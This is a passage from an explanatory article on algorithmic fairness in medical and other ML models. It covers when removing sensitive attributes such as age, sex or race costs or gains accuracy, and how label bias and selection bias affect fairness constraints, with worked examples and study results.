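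Whether adding the attribute back recovers the lost accuracy depends on why it was lost. In the hypothetical clinic, adding age back raises the AUC from 0.50 to 0.70. That recovers all the lost accuracy in the shortcut case but not in the overlap case, where the AUC was 0.96 before removal and age can't replace the lost information about the nerve. There, the clinic would do better to keep the thinning measurement and add age to it. It could then subtract the thinning expected at each patient's age, which in this simplified example would identify every case of glaucoma correctly.

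### Removing only normal ageing

Another option is to remove age only among healthy people, a one-sided form of conditional removal. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, used this to detect HIV infection from brain scans. The 122 patients were about six years older on average than the 223 healthy people, and HIV can speed up brain ageing. They trained the network against an adversary that tried to predict age only in healthy people, so the network had to discard signs of normal ageing but could keep signs of disease that look like ageing.

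This removal raised balanced accuracy on people matched for age from 68.4% to 74.2%. Among the younger people in this group, the network detected 63% of HIV patients, up from 36%. The unconstrained network had mistaken many of these patients for healthy people because the healthy people in its data were younger.

The choice of group in which to remove an attribute affects accuracy when neither group is the obvious healthy one. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl also trained a network to predict sex from the brain scans of 674 adolescents, among whom the girls were further into puberty. Removing pubertal stage among all participants lowered balanced accuracy from 90.3% to 83.0%. Removing it only among girls lowered accuracy to 85.2%, and only among boys to 88.8%.

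## The same population or a new one

When Sharma paired patients of the same age, the pairs formed a population in which age no longer predicted the disease. Removing age then had almost no effect on the AUC, although it lowered the AUC among all patients. The link between age and disease can also weaken or disappear when a model moves to another hospital. The loss in predictive performance from removing an attribute therefore depends on whether the test data come from the same population as the training data.

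### Effective or harmless

Jones and colleagues proved that removal cannot both achieve something and cost nothing when the training and test data have the same distribution. They divide the input into condition features, which the disease causes, and attribute features, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion is a condition feature and the colour of the surrounding skin is an attribute feature. Data are unbiased if the attribute features add nothing to what the condition features already reveal about the outcome:

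P(Y | condition features) = P(Y | condition features, attribute features).

The argument has four steps:

1. An unconstrained model encodes a feature only if the feature helps it to predict the outcome in the training data.
2. Removal is effective if it takes out information about the attribute that the unconstrained model would have encoded. By step 1, the model encodes attribute features only if they help in training, so removal can be effective only if the training data are biased.
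3. Removal is harmless if the new representation carries as much information about the test outcomes as the whole input does. A representation that is independent of the attribute cannot use the attribute features, so removal can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
4. If the training and test data have the same distribution, both are biased or both are unbiased. Removal is then either pointless or costly.

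This result covers every kind of bias but does not give the size of the loss, whereas Zhao and Gordon's minimum covers only differences in base rates. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) repeats the argument and points out that it does not depend on the classifier's design. Harmlessness is a demanding standard because it concerns all the information about the outcome, so a model can fall short of it while its AUC hardly changes.

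A hypothetical hospital has equal numbers of older and younger patients, and a disease affects 90% of the older ones and 10% of the younger ones. An X-ray shows roughly how old the patient is. It also shows a shadow in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, whatever their age. The unconstrained model makes the fewest mistakes by ignoring the shadow and predicting disease for every older patient and no younger ones, since even an older patient without a shadow has a 69% chance of being ill. Its error rate is 10%, compared with 20% for a model that uses only the shadow.

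At a second hospital, the disease affects half of each age group. The unconstrained model is wrong for 50% of patients there, while the model that uses only the shadow is still wrong for 20%. Leaving out the signs of age therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points at the first hospital and raises it by 30 points at the second.

### What unconstrained models encode

The first step of the argument is the weakest. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too little training data might encode an attribute that doesn't help it predict. Removing the attribute could then improve accuracy even on the same population, by narrowing the range of solutions that training can reach. They doubt that this matters for large models trained on large data sets.

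But many developers now start from a model that was pretrained without the diagnoses they want to predict. Its training favored features that distinguish one image from another, and a patient's sex does that whether or not it helps detect pneumonia. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) reports that several detection methods still found sex and race in chest X-ray representations among patients with the same diagnosis, and found demographic signals in X-rays without abnormal findings. Disease therefore can't be the only source of these signals.

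Kim and colleagues measured how much such information contributes to prediction. They used 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients at a Boston hospital and six models pretrained on other data. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they linearly removed it from the representations, retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings and recorded the fall in AUC.

A probe could predict sex from the representation with an AUC of 0.94, but removing sex lowered the model's predictive AUC by less than 0.001. The probe's AUC for race was 0.83, and removing race lowered predictive AUC by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with a probe AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered predictive AUC by 0.018, the most of any characteristic. Removing age lowered it by 0.012.

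The best predictor of the loss of accuracy was how strongly the characteristic was associated with the finding. Kim and colleagues measured this association by the odds ratio, the odds of the finding among patients with the characteristic divided by the odds among the others. It explained 51% of the variation in the loss across 1,440 combinations of characteristic, finding and model. Adding the strength of the encoding explained less than one percentage point more. Age and sex are visible in the same images, but age is associated with enlarged hearts and fluid in the lungs, so a classifier can use it to predict those findings.

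For pretrained models, the first step of the argument fails, and linear removal of sex can work with almost no loss of accuracy on the same population. But a nonlinear probe still predicted sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91 after removal, so the representations were far from independent of either. Kim and colleagues also tried a form of nonlinear removal on five characteristics. Removing sex or race still reduced accuracy the least, by about a fifth as much as removing heart failure.

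Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found excess encoding with a stronger, nonlinear method. They used five tables of personal records, after deleting half of the positive cases in the group with the lower base rate. On the US census data, the best probe predicted group among people with the same outcome with an AUC of 0.99. Conditional removal lowered this to 0.55, while the AUC for the outcome fell from 0.89 to 0.86. On a Dutch data set, the probe's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.56 and the AUC for the outcome from 0.90 to 0.89. The unconstrained models had encoded much more about the group than was needed to predict the outcome.

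Overall removal lowered AUC much more on the same five tables, by 0.07 to 0.19. The argument implies such a loss when the attribute helps prediction, as it did here because the deletions had widened the base-rate gap in both the training and the test data.

### Three sources of bias

Attribute features can become useful for prediction in three ways, according to Jones and colleagues:

- The condition looks different in one group. If doctors diagnose women later, for example, women's X-rays will show more advanced disease.
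- The condition is more common in one group, which is the base-rate gap.
- The people who label the data treat one group differently, for example by recording the same X-ray as healthy more often when the patient is a woman.

Any of these differences can be legitimate or spurious, as with the link between age and glaucoma. Jones and colleagues assume in their experiments that the differences are spurious and will be absent when the model is in use. They write that in practice someone who knows the field has to decide whether they are legitimate.

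### Planting the bias

Jones and colleagues tested their argument on two collections of chest X-rays, two of skin images and PAPILA, the collection of eye photographs. The sensitive attribute was sex, age, race or skin type, which gave eleven pairings of collection and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three altered versions for each pairing. Each alteration affected half of the ill patients in one group: women, people aged 60 or over, people who were not white, or people with darker skin.

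- To make the condition look different, they blurred the images of these patients.
- To make it less common, they deleted the patients.
- To make the labels differ, they relabelled the patients as healthy.

On each of the four versions, they trained an unconstrained network, a network with adversarial overall removal and a network with conditional removal. They repeated everything five times, for a total of 660 training runs.

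When both training and test data came from the original version, removal left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups in all eleven pairings. This agrees with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the losses. If the original data had been unbiased, removal should have neither helped nor hurt accuracy. Either the data already contained some bias, which Jones and colleagues consider typical of real data, or the adversary damaged features unrelated to the attribute.

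They then trained networks on the altered versions and tested them on the original data, which did not have the planted bias. Removal helped mainly when the condition looked different between groups and the attribute was easy to read from the images, where it raised accuracy for the group with the blurred images. It helped little when the planted bias was in the base rates or the labels.

The network probably used the blurring as a shortcut. Only images of ill patients from one group were blurred, so blur was evidence of both illness and group membership. A network that relies on blur has less evidence to use when images are sharp, and an adversary that penalises signs of the group discourages the network from relying on blur. Deleting or relabelling patients adds no such cue to the images.

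Unequal base rates put overall removal at a further disadvantage. At the first hypothetical hospital, the shadow appears in 74% of older patients and 26% of younger ones, because more of the older ones are ill. The shadow therefore contains information about age, which overall removal must also hide. The best predictions that are independent of age have an error rate of 43% there. At the second hospital, the same rules have an error rate of 30%, which is better than the unconstrained model's 50% but worse than the 20% that the shadow alone would give. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that independence from the attribute does not guarantee that a representation keeps the condition features intact.

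This can't be the whole explanation, because conditional removal would leave the shadow in place, yet it showed the same trends as overall removal in the experiments. The planted difference in base rates was also much smaller than in the example, so an unconstrained network may hardly have used it, and removal would then have had little to correct.

In these experiments, blurring half the images is a crude stand-in for late diagnosis. A realistic test needs biased training data and unbiased test data. As Jones and colleagues note, developers rarely know all the biases in a real data set, and a developer who had unbiased data could train on it and would not need to remove the sensitive attribute.

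### When the attribute is hard to read

Jones and colleagues also compared the effect of removal with how easily a network could predict the attribute from the images. Sex was hardest to predict from the eye and skin images and easiest from the chest X-rays. When the attribute was easy to predict, removal tended to help the group with the planted bias and leave results for the other group about the same, but when it was hard to predict, removal made accuracy substantially worse for both groups.

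The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between readability and the effect of removal was 0.60 for the group without planted bias and 0.56 for the group with it. Tau compares every two pairings, so eleven pairings give 55 comparisons. A value of 0.60 means that in 44 of them the pairing with the more readable attribute also came out better after removal. For conditional removal, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.60.

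It seems strange that removing a barely detectable attribute should reduce accuracy the most. Jones and colleagues suggest that an attribute that is hard to detect may be entangled with the signs of disease, so an adversary that removes one also removes the other. An easily detected attribute may have features of its own, which the network can drop without losing accuracy.

The correlation may also partly reflect the amount of data or the type of image. The six most readable pairings were all chest X-rays, and the five least readable were all eye or skin images. PAPILA contains photographs of fewer than 500 eyes, while each of the X-ray collections has more than 200,000 images. Jones and colleagues also gave the adversary the same weight on every collection, and that weight may have been far too high where the attribute was barely detectable.

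The results from pretrained models favour these explanations over a general rule. Kim and colleagues used a single type of image and edited finished representations without training an adversary. In their results, how easily an attribute could be predicted from the representation was little help in estimating how much accuracy would fall when it was removed. An attribute that is easy to predict therefore seems to be a warning sign of lost accuracy under adversarial training, especially on small data sets, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy other removal methods will lose.

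### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Real hospitals differ in more ways than a planted bias can reproduce. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Each network predicted one of four labels: fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or no finding. The sensitive attribute was age, sex, race, or sex and race combined. They compared unconstrained training with five other methods, running each of the six with twelve settings and three times per setting. Two of the methods used an adversary to remove the attribute, one overall and one conditionally.

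The fairness measure was the gap in missed diagnoses, meaning how much more often a network classified ill patients as healthy in one group than in another. Among the unconstrained networks, this gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, it was 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Overall adversarial removal and a method that gives more weight to the group with the worst results both closed the gap on new patients from the same Boston data, at a similar AUC.

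Other measures got worse. Networks that were fairer when predicting "no finding" tended to have larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. Average precision and F1 score also fell. Both depend on the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, which AUC does not measure.

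Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on a combined set of five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For all 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC on the combined set, although the AUC itself can still fall at a new hospital.

Fairness carried over much less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere (correlation 0.98). But for a collapsed lung, with sex and race combined, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute and only weakly positive in another three.

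The reason is that X-rays from a new hospital can be harder to classify for one group than for another. One network trained on the Californian X-rays wrongly classified ill men and ill women there as healthy about equally often. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate was 3.2 points higher for women, mostly because it had risen by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men. This gap could not have been predicted from the Californian data.

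A developer with data from only one hospital has to choose a network using that data alone. Yang and colleagues took the networks with a satisfactory AUC in Boston and compared eight ways of choosing among them, over 42 combinations of outside collection, label and attribute. Choosing the network from which a probe could recover the least about the attribute gave smaller fairness gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the network that was fairest in Boston. Overall, adversarial removal also gave smaller gaps than any other training method.

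The p-values reported for these comparisons are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷. No rank test on 42 settings could give a p-value that small, so Yang and colleagues must have calculated it on their 1,000 resamples of the settings. The averages are more informative than the p-values, though individual settings may differ from them. The result also concerns fairness, and doesn't show that removal made the networks more accurate at other hospitals.

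Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove an attribute thoroughly, and suggest that this failure explains earlier successes like this one. Weakening an encoding that is stronger than necessary can act as mild regularization, which helps a network generalize. Complete removal would have caused the larger losses in accuracy that the theory predicts.

### An unchanged AUC is not an unchanged model

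Jones and colleagues found that removing sensitive attributes never helped on the same population, and Yang and colleagues found that it closed fairness gaps there with almost no loss in AUC. The two results are compatible because some large changes barely affect AUC.

Suppose two groups are the same size and have the same rate of illness. In each group, the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves, with ill patients scoring 1.4 standard deviations higher on average. But scores in one group are shifted down by 0.4 standard deviations. With a single threshold halfway between the average scores of ill and healthy patients, the model misses 31% of ill patients in the lower-scoring group and 18% in the other. If removing the sensitive attribute eliminates the shift, the model misses 24% in both groups, and its AUC rises only from 0.834 to 0.839.

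As He and colleagues showed, a shift between groups affects only pairs from different groups. Here it makes some of those pairs easier to rank and others harder, and the two effects nearly cancel. A 12-point gap in missed diagnoses can therefore appear or vanish with almost no change in the AUC.

Conditional removal makes predictions miscalibrated when the base rates differ. Suppose the disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of the other, and a certain score is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones. After perfect conditional removal, this factor of four is the same in both groups. In the first group, the score raises the odds of illness from 3:7 to 12:7, a risk of 63%. In the second, it raises them from 1:9 to 4:9, a risk of 31%. The model assigns the same probability to that score in both groups, so the probability is wrong for at least one of them. Overall removal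 causes miscalibration more directly, because it forces the average prediction to be the same in groups whose true averages are 30% and 10%.

Parikh and colleagues measured this on chest X-rays after deleting half of the ill women from the data to widen the base-rate gap. The last column shows how much the error in average predicted risk differed between the groups.

| Condition | Removal | AUC | Calibration gap |
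|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs | none | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| | overall | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| | conditional | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | none | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| | overall | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| | conditional | 0.84 | 0.05 |

Removal barely reduced the AUC. But in predicting fluid in the lungs, overall removal made the average predicted risk 10 points further off for one group than for the other. This counts as harm under Jones and colleagues' definition, because the attribute features would have prevented the error.

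The choice of measure also explains an apparent conflict between two studies of linear removal from pretrained models. Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and age together, which lowered the AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between sexes or age groups. Removing race changed the gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. But in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed sex, race and age together and narrowed the gap in how often ill patients under 40 and those in the largest age group were wrongly called healthy. With representations from BiomedCLIP, a model pretrained on biomedical images and text, the younger patients' excess fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points, and the AUC fell by about 0.02. With RAD-DINO, the excess fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points, and the AUC fell by about 0.01.

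Kim and colleagues compared the AUC within each group, which doesn't change when all of a group's scores shift together. Askari and Golnari compared missed diagnoses at fixed thresholds, and the number of these does depend on such a shift. Their result is a little optimistic because they fitted the edit on all the patients, including those in the test data. They also repeated the experiment only three times. Removal overcorrected for some patients. With BiomedCLIP, diagnoses in patients aged 80 or over were missed 2.7 points less often than in the largest group before removal, and 3.5 points more often afterwards.

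### When the base rates change

A new hospital may have different base rates even if the disease looks the same. Parikh and colleagues prove that conditional removal, unlike overall removal, still works when base rates change.

Suppose a representation records only whether the shadow is present, and the shadow again appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in both groups. If half of each group is ill, the shadow appears in 50% of each, so the representation is independent of the group. At a hospital where 60% of one group and 20% of the other are ill, the shadow appears in 56% of the first group and 32% of the second, so the same model's representation now carries information about the group. Within each group, however, the shadow still appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones.

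Parikh and colleagues confirmed this by training models on data with equal base rates and testing them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With overall removal, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional removal, the difference between their error rates stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. Their rates of positive predictions came to differ by up to 0.32, which is appropriate when one group is ill more often. A data owner who uses overall removal can therefore guarantee demographic parity only for the population used to fit the removal.

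Conditional removal loses this advantage if the disease differs between the groups. If doctors diagnose women later, an ill woman's disease is typically more severe than an ill man's. Matching the two groups' representations then gives a woman with severe disease the same representation as a man with a milder case, so the score no longer has the same medical meaning for both.

If the disease does look the same, a hospital can repair the calibration that conditional removal damages. The score that is four times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones has that same ratio in both groups and at every hospital. A hospital that knows its own base rates and the patient's group can therefore multiply the group's odds of illness by four. If 20% of the group is ill, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a risk of 50%.

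## Recorded outcomes and true outcomes

Nearly every accuracy figure so far measures how often a model agrees with the recorded outcomes, which can be wrong. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that US health care providers used to find high-risk patients. It predicted each patient's health costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Providers had spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than other patients with the same score.

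Label bias means that recorded labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. A model can learn to reproduce these errors, which raises its accuracy on the recorded labels. Removing the sensitive attribute can therefore lower measured accuracy while raising accuracy on the true outcomes.

### A model that learns the error

A hypothetical clinic has 100 patients in each of two groups, and 40 in each group are ill. A blood test identifies every ill patient. The records for group 1 are right, but doctors recorded 24 of the 40 ill patients in group 2 (60%) as healthy.

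The unconstrained model is trained on the records, with the test result and the patient's group as inputs. Of the 40 patients in group 2 with a positive test, only 16 have a record of illness. The model therefore matches the most records by predicting that everyone in group 2 is healthy. Its predictions differ from 16 of the 200 records, but they are wrong for 40 of the 200 patients.

A model given only the test result has to treat both groups alike. Of the 80 patients with a positive test, 56 are recorded as ill, so the model predicts illness for all 80. Its predictions differ from 24 records but are correct for every patient.

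| Information in the model | Agreement with the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test result and group | 92% | 80% |
| Test result only | 88% | 100% |

Removing group membership lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points when measured against recorded outcomes, but raises it by 20 when measured against true outcomes. This is overall removal in the strict sense, because the test is positive for 40% of each group and so gives no information about group membership.

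Checking calibration against the records would not expose the problem. Among group 2 patients with a positive test, 40% have a record of illness, so the prediction that best fits the records, 40%, is also calibrated against them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulations, where the predictor stayed calibrated against the biased label however large the bias became.

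Removal helps here because most ill patients are still recorded as ill. If group 2 made up 90% of the patients, 54% of all ill patients would be recorded as healthy, and the model that doesn't use the group would predict that nobody was ill. Removing the group prevents a model from applying the error to one group only, but it doesn't correct any labels.

### Learning the error through proxies

Ceccon, Cornacchia et al. (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured this effect on real data. They changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, then tested the models on the original labels. The models did not receive the sensitive attribute as an input and could infer it only through proxies. The table shows the true positive rate when 0%, 20% and 80% of the group's positive labels were changed. The proxy column gives the AUC of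 a classifier that predicts the attribute from the other features.

| Data and outcome | Proxy AUC | Group with wrong labels | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, high income | 0.93 | women: 53%, 40%, 7% | men: 61%, 61%, 60% |
| Chest X-rays, disease | 1.00 | women: 44%, 40%, 18% | men: 46%, 49%, 59% |
| Employment survey, has a job | 0.68 | not white: 79%, 77%, 69% | white: 83%, 82%, 77% |
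| COMPAS, does not reoffend | 0.69 | Black: 68%, 55%, 11% | white: 85%, 76%, 33% |

With strong proxies, the wrong labels affected predictions almost entirely for the group that had them. With weak proxies, they affected predictions for both groups, and white defendants in the COMPAS data lost most of their correct predictions although their labels were unchanged. When the features most closely correlated with the attribute were deleted one at a time, the gap between the groups grew less as more wrong labels were added. That supports removing proxies, but the COMPAS row shows that the gap can stay steady while a model gets worse for everyone.

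Missing data did much less harm than wrong labels. When the labels were right, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data left the gap in true positive rates about the same in most cases. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, the gap was smaller in six of eight cases with the group removed than with it kept, although most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

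### Which constraint recovers the best classifier

A developer who suspects label bias could impose a fairness constraint to try to cancel it. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this produces the most accurate classifier on true outcomes. They assume that the best classifier gives positive predictions to the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, with its errors falling at random, so the true base rates are equal. They also assume unlimited data, and accurate records for the advantaged group. In the disadvantaged group, some positives are either missing from the data or, as in the clinic, recorded as negative, at random and regardless of their features.

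A model can learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled data if positive cases are missing. Suppose the best classifier would accept 90 people from the disadvantaged group, 60 of them positive and 30 negative. If two-thirds of the positives never enter the data, 20 positives and 30 negatives remain, and a model that minimises its errors on this data rejects all of them.

The constraint that works in every case is equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that compares only true positive rates:

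P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

The positives that are still labeled correctly in the data are a random sample of all cases whose true outcome is positive. The best classifier therefore has the same true positive rate on the biased data as on the true outcomes, and it satisfies the constraint. Rejecting the whole disadvantaged group would lower that group's true positive rate to zero, so the model would also have to reject everyone in the advantaged group to satisfy the constraint. Each rejected positive in the advantaged group would then count as an error on the recorded data.

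That deterrent weakens when the advantaged group is small or the outcome is hard to predict. Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier, however severe the bias, if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time. If the disadvantaged group is up to a third of the population, the guarantee requires an error rate below a quarter.

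Equalized odds fails when labels are wrong, because it also compares false positive rates. In the clinic, the blood test gives no false positives in group 1. In group 2, 24 of the 84 patients recorded as healthy are ill, so the test appears to have a 29% false positive rate, and the constraint rules out a perfect predictor. The classifier that satisfies the constraint with the fewest recorded errors falsely diagnoses 29% of the healthy patients in group 1. Its predictions match 79% of the records and are correct for 91% of the patients.

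Conditional removal has the same problem. Among patients recorded as healthy, the test is positive for 29% of group 2 and for nobody in group 1, so a positive result reveals the group. A method that conditions on the recorded label would have to make a perfect test less accurate. Removing the attribute only among people recorded as ill avoids this, and corresponds to equal opportunity. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl used the same kind of one-sided removal on brain scans, applying it only to healthy people.

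Blum and Stangl are right to reject demographic parity when positive examples are missing from the data, but they also reject it when labels are wrong, where their own assumptions imply that demographic parity works. Changing a label doesn't change who is in the data, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of each group. In the clinic, the model that uses only the test result satisfies parity and agrees with at least as many of the records as any other classifier that does.

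### Wrong labels and missing people

Favier and colleagues reach the same conclusion about parity with a different method. They imagine a fair world that nobody can observe, and judge a model by its accuracy there. Under label bias, some labels in the data differ from those in the fair world, with a probability that depends only on the true outcome and the group. Under selection bias, the labels are correct, but a person's chance of being in the data depends on the outcome and the group. The Dutch tax administration's fraud data may have selection bias, because they were based heavily on tips from citizens, who may have been more willing to report people of other nationalities.

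If the fair world satisfies demographic parity, a model that aims for parity on data with label bias moves closer to the true outcomes. With selection bias, it can overcorrect. Suppose the clinic's records are all correct, but 24 of the ill patients in group 2 never entered them. The test is then positive for 40 of 100 patients in group 1 and 16 of 76 in group 2, or 21%. To equalize these rates, a developer has to classify some healthy people as ill or some ill people as healthy. Conditional removal does not reduce accuracy here, because among people with the same outcome, the test result is the same for both groups.

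When the true base rates are equal, overall removal is therefore better suited to bias from wrong labels, and conditional removal to bias from people missing from the data.

In experiments on artificial data with equal true base rates, Favier and colleagues trained models on biased data and tested them on the original labels. An adversarial method was the most accurate under label bias, but it did poorly under selection bias, overcorrecting at the expense of one group. The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues did poorly under both.

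The next table gives the theoretical results for each constraint and for reweighting, which counts the disadvantaged group's recorded positives more heavily until the group's share of positives matches the other group's.

| Correction | Positives missing | Positives recorded as negative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | recovers | recovers | recovers |
| Equalized odds | recovers | fails | fails |
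| Demographic parity | fails | recovers | fails |
| Reweighting | recovers | recovers | fails |

Reweighting fails in the last column because two biases can cancel out in the share of positives. Blum and Stangl's example, scaled to 240 people, has 60 positives and 180 negatives. If 120 of the negatives are missing and half of the positives are labeled negative, the data contain 30 recorded positives among 120 people. The share is still 25%, so reweighting makes no correction.

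All of these results assume that errors in the records occur at random within a group. If doctors overlook mainly the mild cases in one group, the positives they record are unusually severe, and equal opportunity on recorded outcomes no longer matches equal opportunity on true outcomes.

### Students with two sets of labels

Testing the theory requires data with both the biased label and one closer to the truth. Simulated labels are a weak substitute because they are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions, as *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* points out. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, Lenders and Calders (2022) therefore started from existing records of school students' study habits, free time and exam grades. They treated passing or failing the exam as the fair label, since the exam gave every student a chance to show what they could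 do. For the biased label, they asked participants to predict each student's grade from limited information. They expected stereotypes of boys as lazy or immature to influence the predictions, and a pilot study confirmed a bias against boys.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten fairness methods on these data, with 856 students. Four methods change the training data, five change the training procedure, and one sets a separate threshold for each group after training. Two of the ten, those of Zemel and colleagues and of Madras and colleagues, remove the attribute from a representation. Every model learned from the participants' predictions.

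The fairer models were less accurate on test labels that also came from the participants, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the exam results. Methods with the better trade-off on the participants' labels did worse on the exam results, so a developer with only those biased labels would have chosen the wrong method.

Defrance and colleagues also tested the methods on US census data, where they believe the labels are free of this bias. Stricter limits on unfairness reduced performance there. In predicting who has public health insurance, the unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.81, and the method of Zemel and colleagues had an AUC of 0.63. The joint gain on the school data is therefore evidence about wrong labels, not about fairness methods in general. It also comes from a single small data set, and the exam used there may itself be biased.

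Such data sets are still very scarce. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) created more from real student records in which the two sexes had similar pass rates, and treated those results as true. They used the same school records and records from two online Open University courses. The researchers then created label bias by lowering one group's scores before applying the pass mark, and selection bias by deleting people from the data. On the original results, fairness and accuracy did not conflict. As the theory predicts, label bias distorted measured accuracy and equalized odds but not the parity gap, while selection bias distorted every measure.

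They found no conflict partly because of how they chose the data. The pass rates of the two sexes differed by less than 6 percentage points, so Zhao and Gordon's minimum was already close to zero. Their experiments also left out methods that intervene during training, including adversarial removal.

Wrong labels can also distort measurements of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline objects in images, and corrupted the outlines used as labels for one group. As the corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between the groups seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted outlines, but it grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones.

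### The same records, a different truth

The claim that labels are biased needs evidence. Suppose the clinic's doctors recorded everything correctly. The blood test is positive for 40 patients in each group, but only 16 of those in group 2 are ill, perhaps because a harmless condition common in that group also triggers the test. The records are the same as before, but the unconstrained model's true accuracy is now 92% and that of the model without the group is 88%, so removing the group lowers accuracy by 4 points with no benefit.

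No statistic calculated from the records can distinguish these two clinics, because their records are identical. Ceccon and colleagues propose measuring label bias by how much harder it is to separate positives from negatives in the disadvantaged group. This measure usually rose when they added wrong labels, but it would also rise if the outcome were harder to predict for that group. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

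Records can still rule out some explanations. In one of Favier and colleagues' examples, the share of men with a positive label is 0% for those with a bachelor's degree, 75% for those with a master's and 100% for those with a doctorate. For women the shares are 0%, 50% and 67%, two-thirds of the men's at every level. These figures would arise if men and women with the same degree deserved the same outcome and a third of the deserving women had the wrong label. They don't fit the explanation that men and women deserve the positive outcome equally often overall and label errors created the whole gap, because the shared base rate would have to be 71% to fit the men's records and between 27% and 41% to fit the women's. Fitting the records proves little about an explanation, though, since the same figures would arise if the labels were correct and women's true rates were two-thirds of men's.

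The fairness constraints don't avoid this problem. Blum and Stangl's results start from equal true base rates, so a developer who relies on them assumes part of the answer. Blum and Stangl support this assumption with the example of crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group much more often. For other outcomes, such as glaucoma at different ages, the true base rates do differ.

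### Evidence that can settle it

An audit tests the people who assign the labels. Researchers give them cases that are identical except for the person's group, as in randomised studies where employers receive matching résumés under different names. If the labels differ, the labellers are biased, but the audit doesn't show how many labels in a particular data set are wrong.

Researchers can check labels against later outcomes, for example by comparing a teacher's prediction with an exam result, or a doctor's first opinion with a diagnosis made several years later. But some outcomes are never observed. Lenders and Calders point out that rejected job applicants never get the chance to show how well they would have done the job. Similarly, a bank can't observe whether people it turned down would have repaid.

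A second labeller can fill that gap for a sample of people. If the clinic's doctors made the errors in the first version of the example, 29% of the group 2 patients recorded as healthy are ill. Re-examining a random 20 of them would find about six ill patients, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 2,600. If the records are right, it would find none. Real errors are usually rarer and need larger samples. The second opinion must also be independent of whatever caused the first error, because a second doctor with the same prejudice would confirm the wrong records. A laboratory test or a different kind of measurement, such as a patient's health instead of their costs, is safer.

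A small sample with both recorded and true labels can also help correct the training. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) uses such a sample to estimate how often each group's labels are wrong. The network predicts the true outcome, and a short program converts that prediction into the label the records would show. For an ill patient in group 2, the program would turn a 100% chance of illness into a 40% chance of being recorded as ill, which matches the data without teaching the network that the patient is healthy. The method improved both fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels, but the error rates must come from a source other than the biased records. If the network has to learn them from those records while also learning to predict the outcome, several solutions fit equally well, and some of them are biased classifiers.
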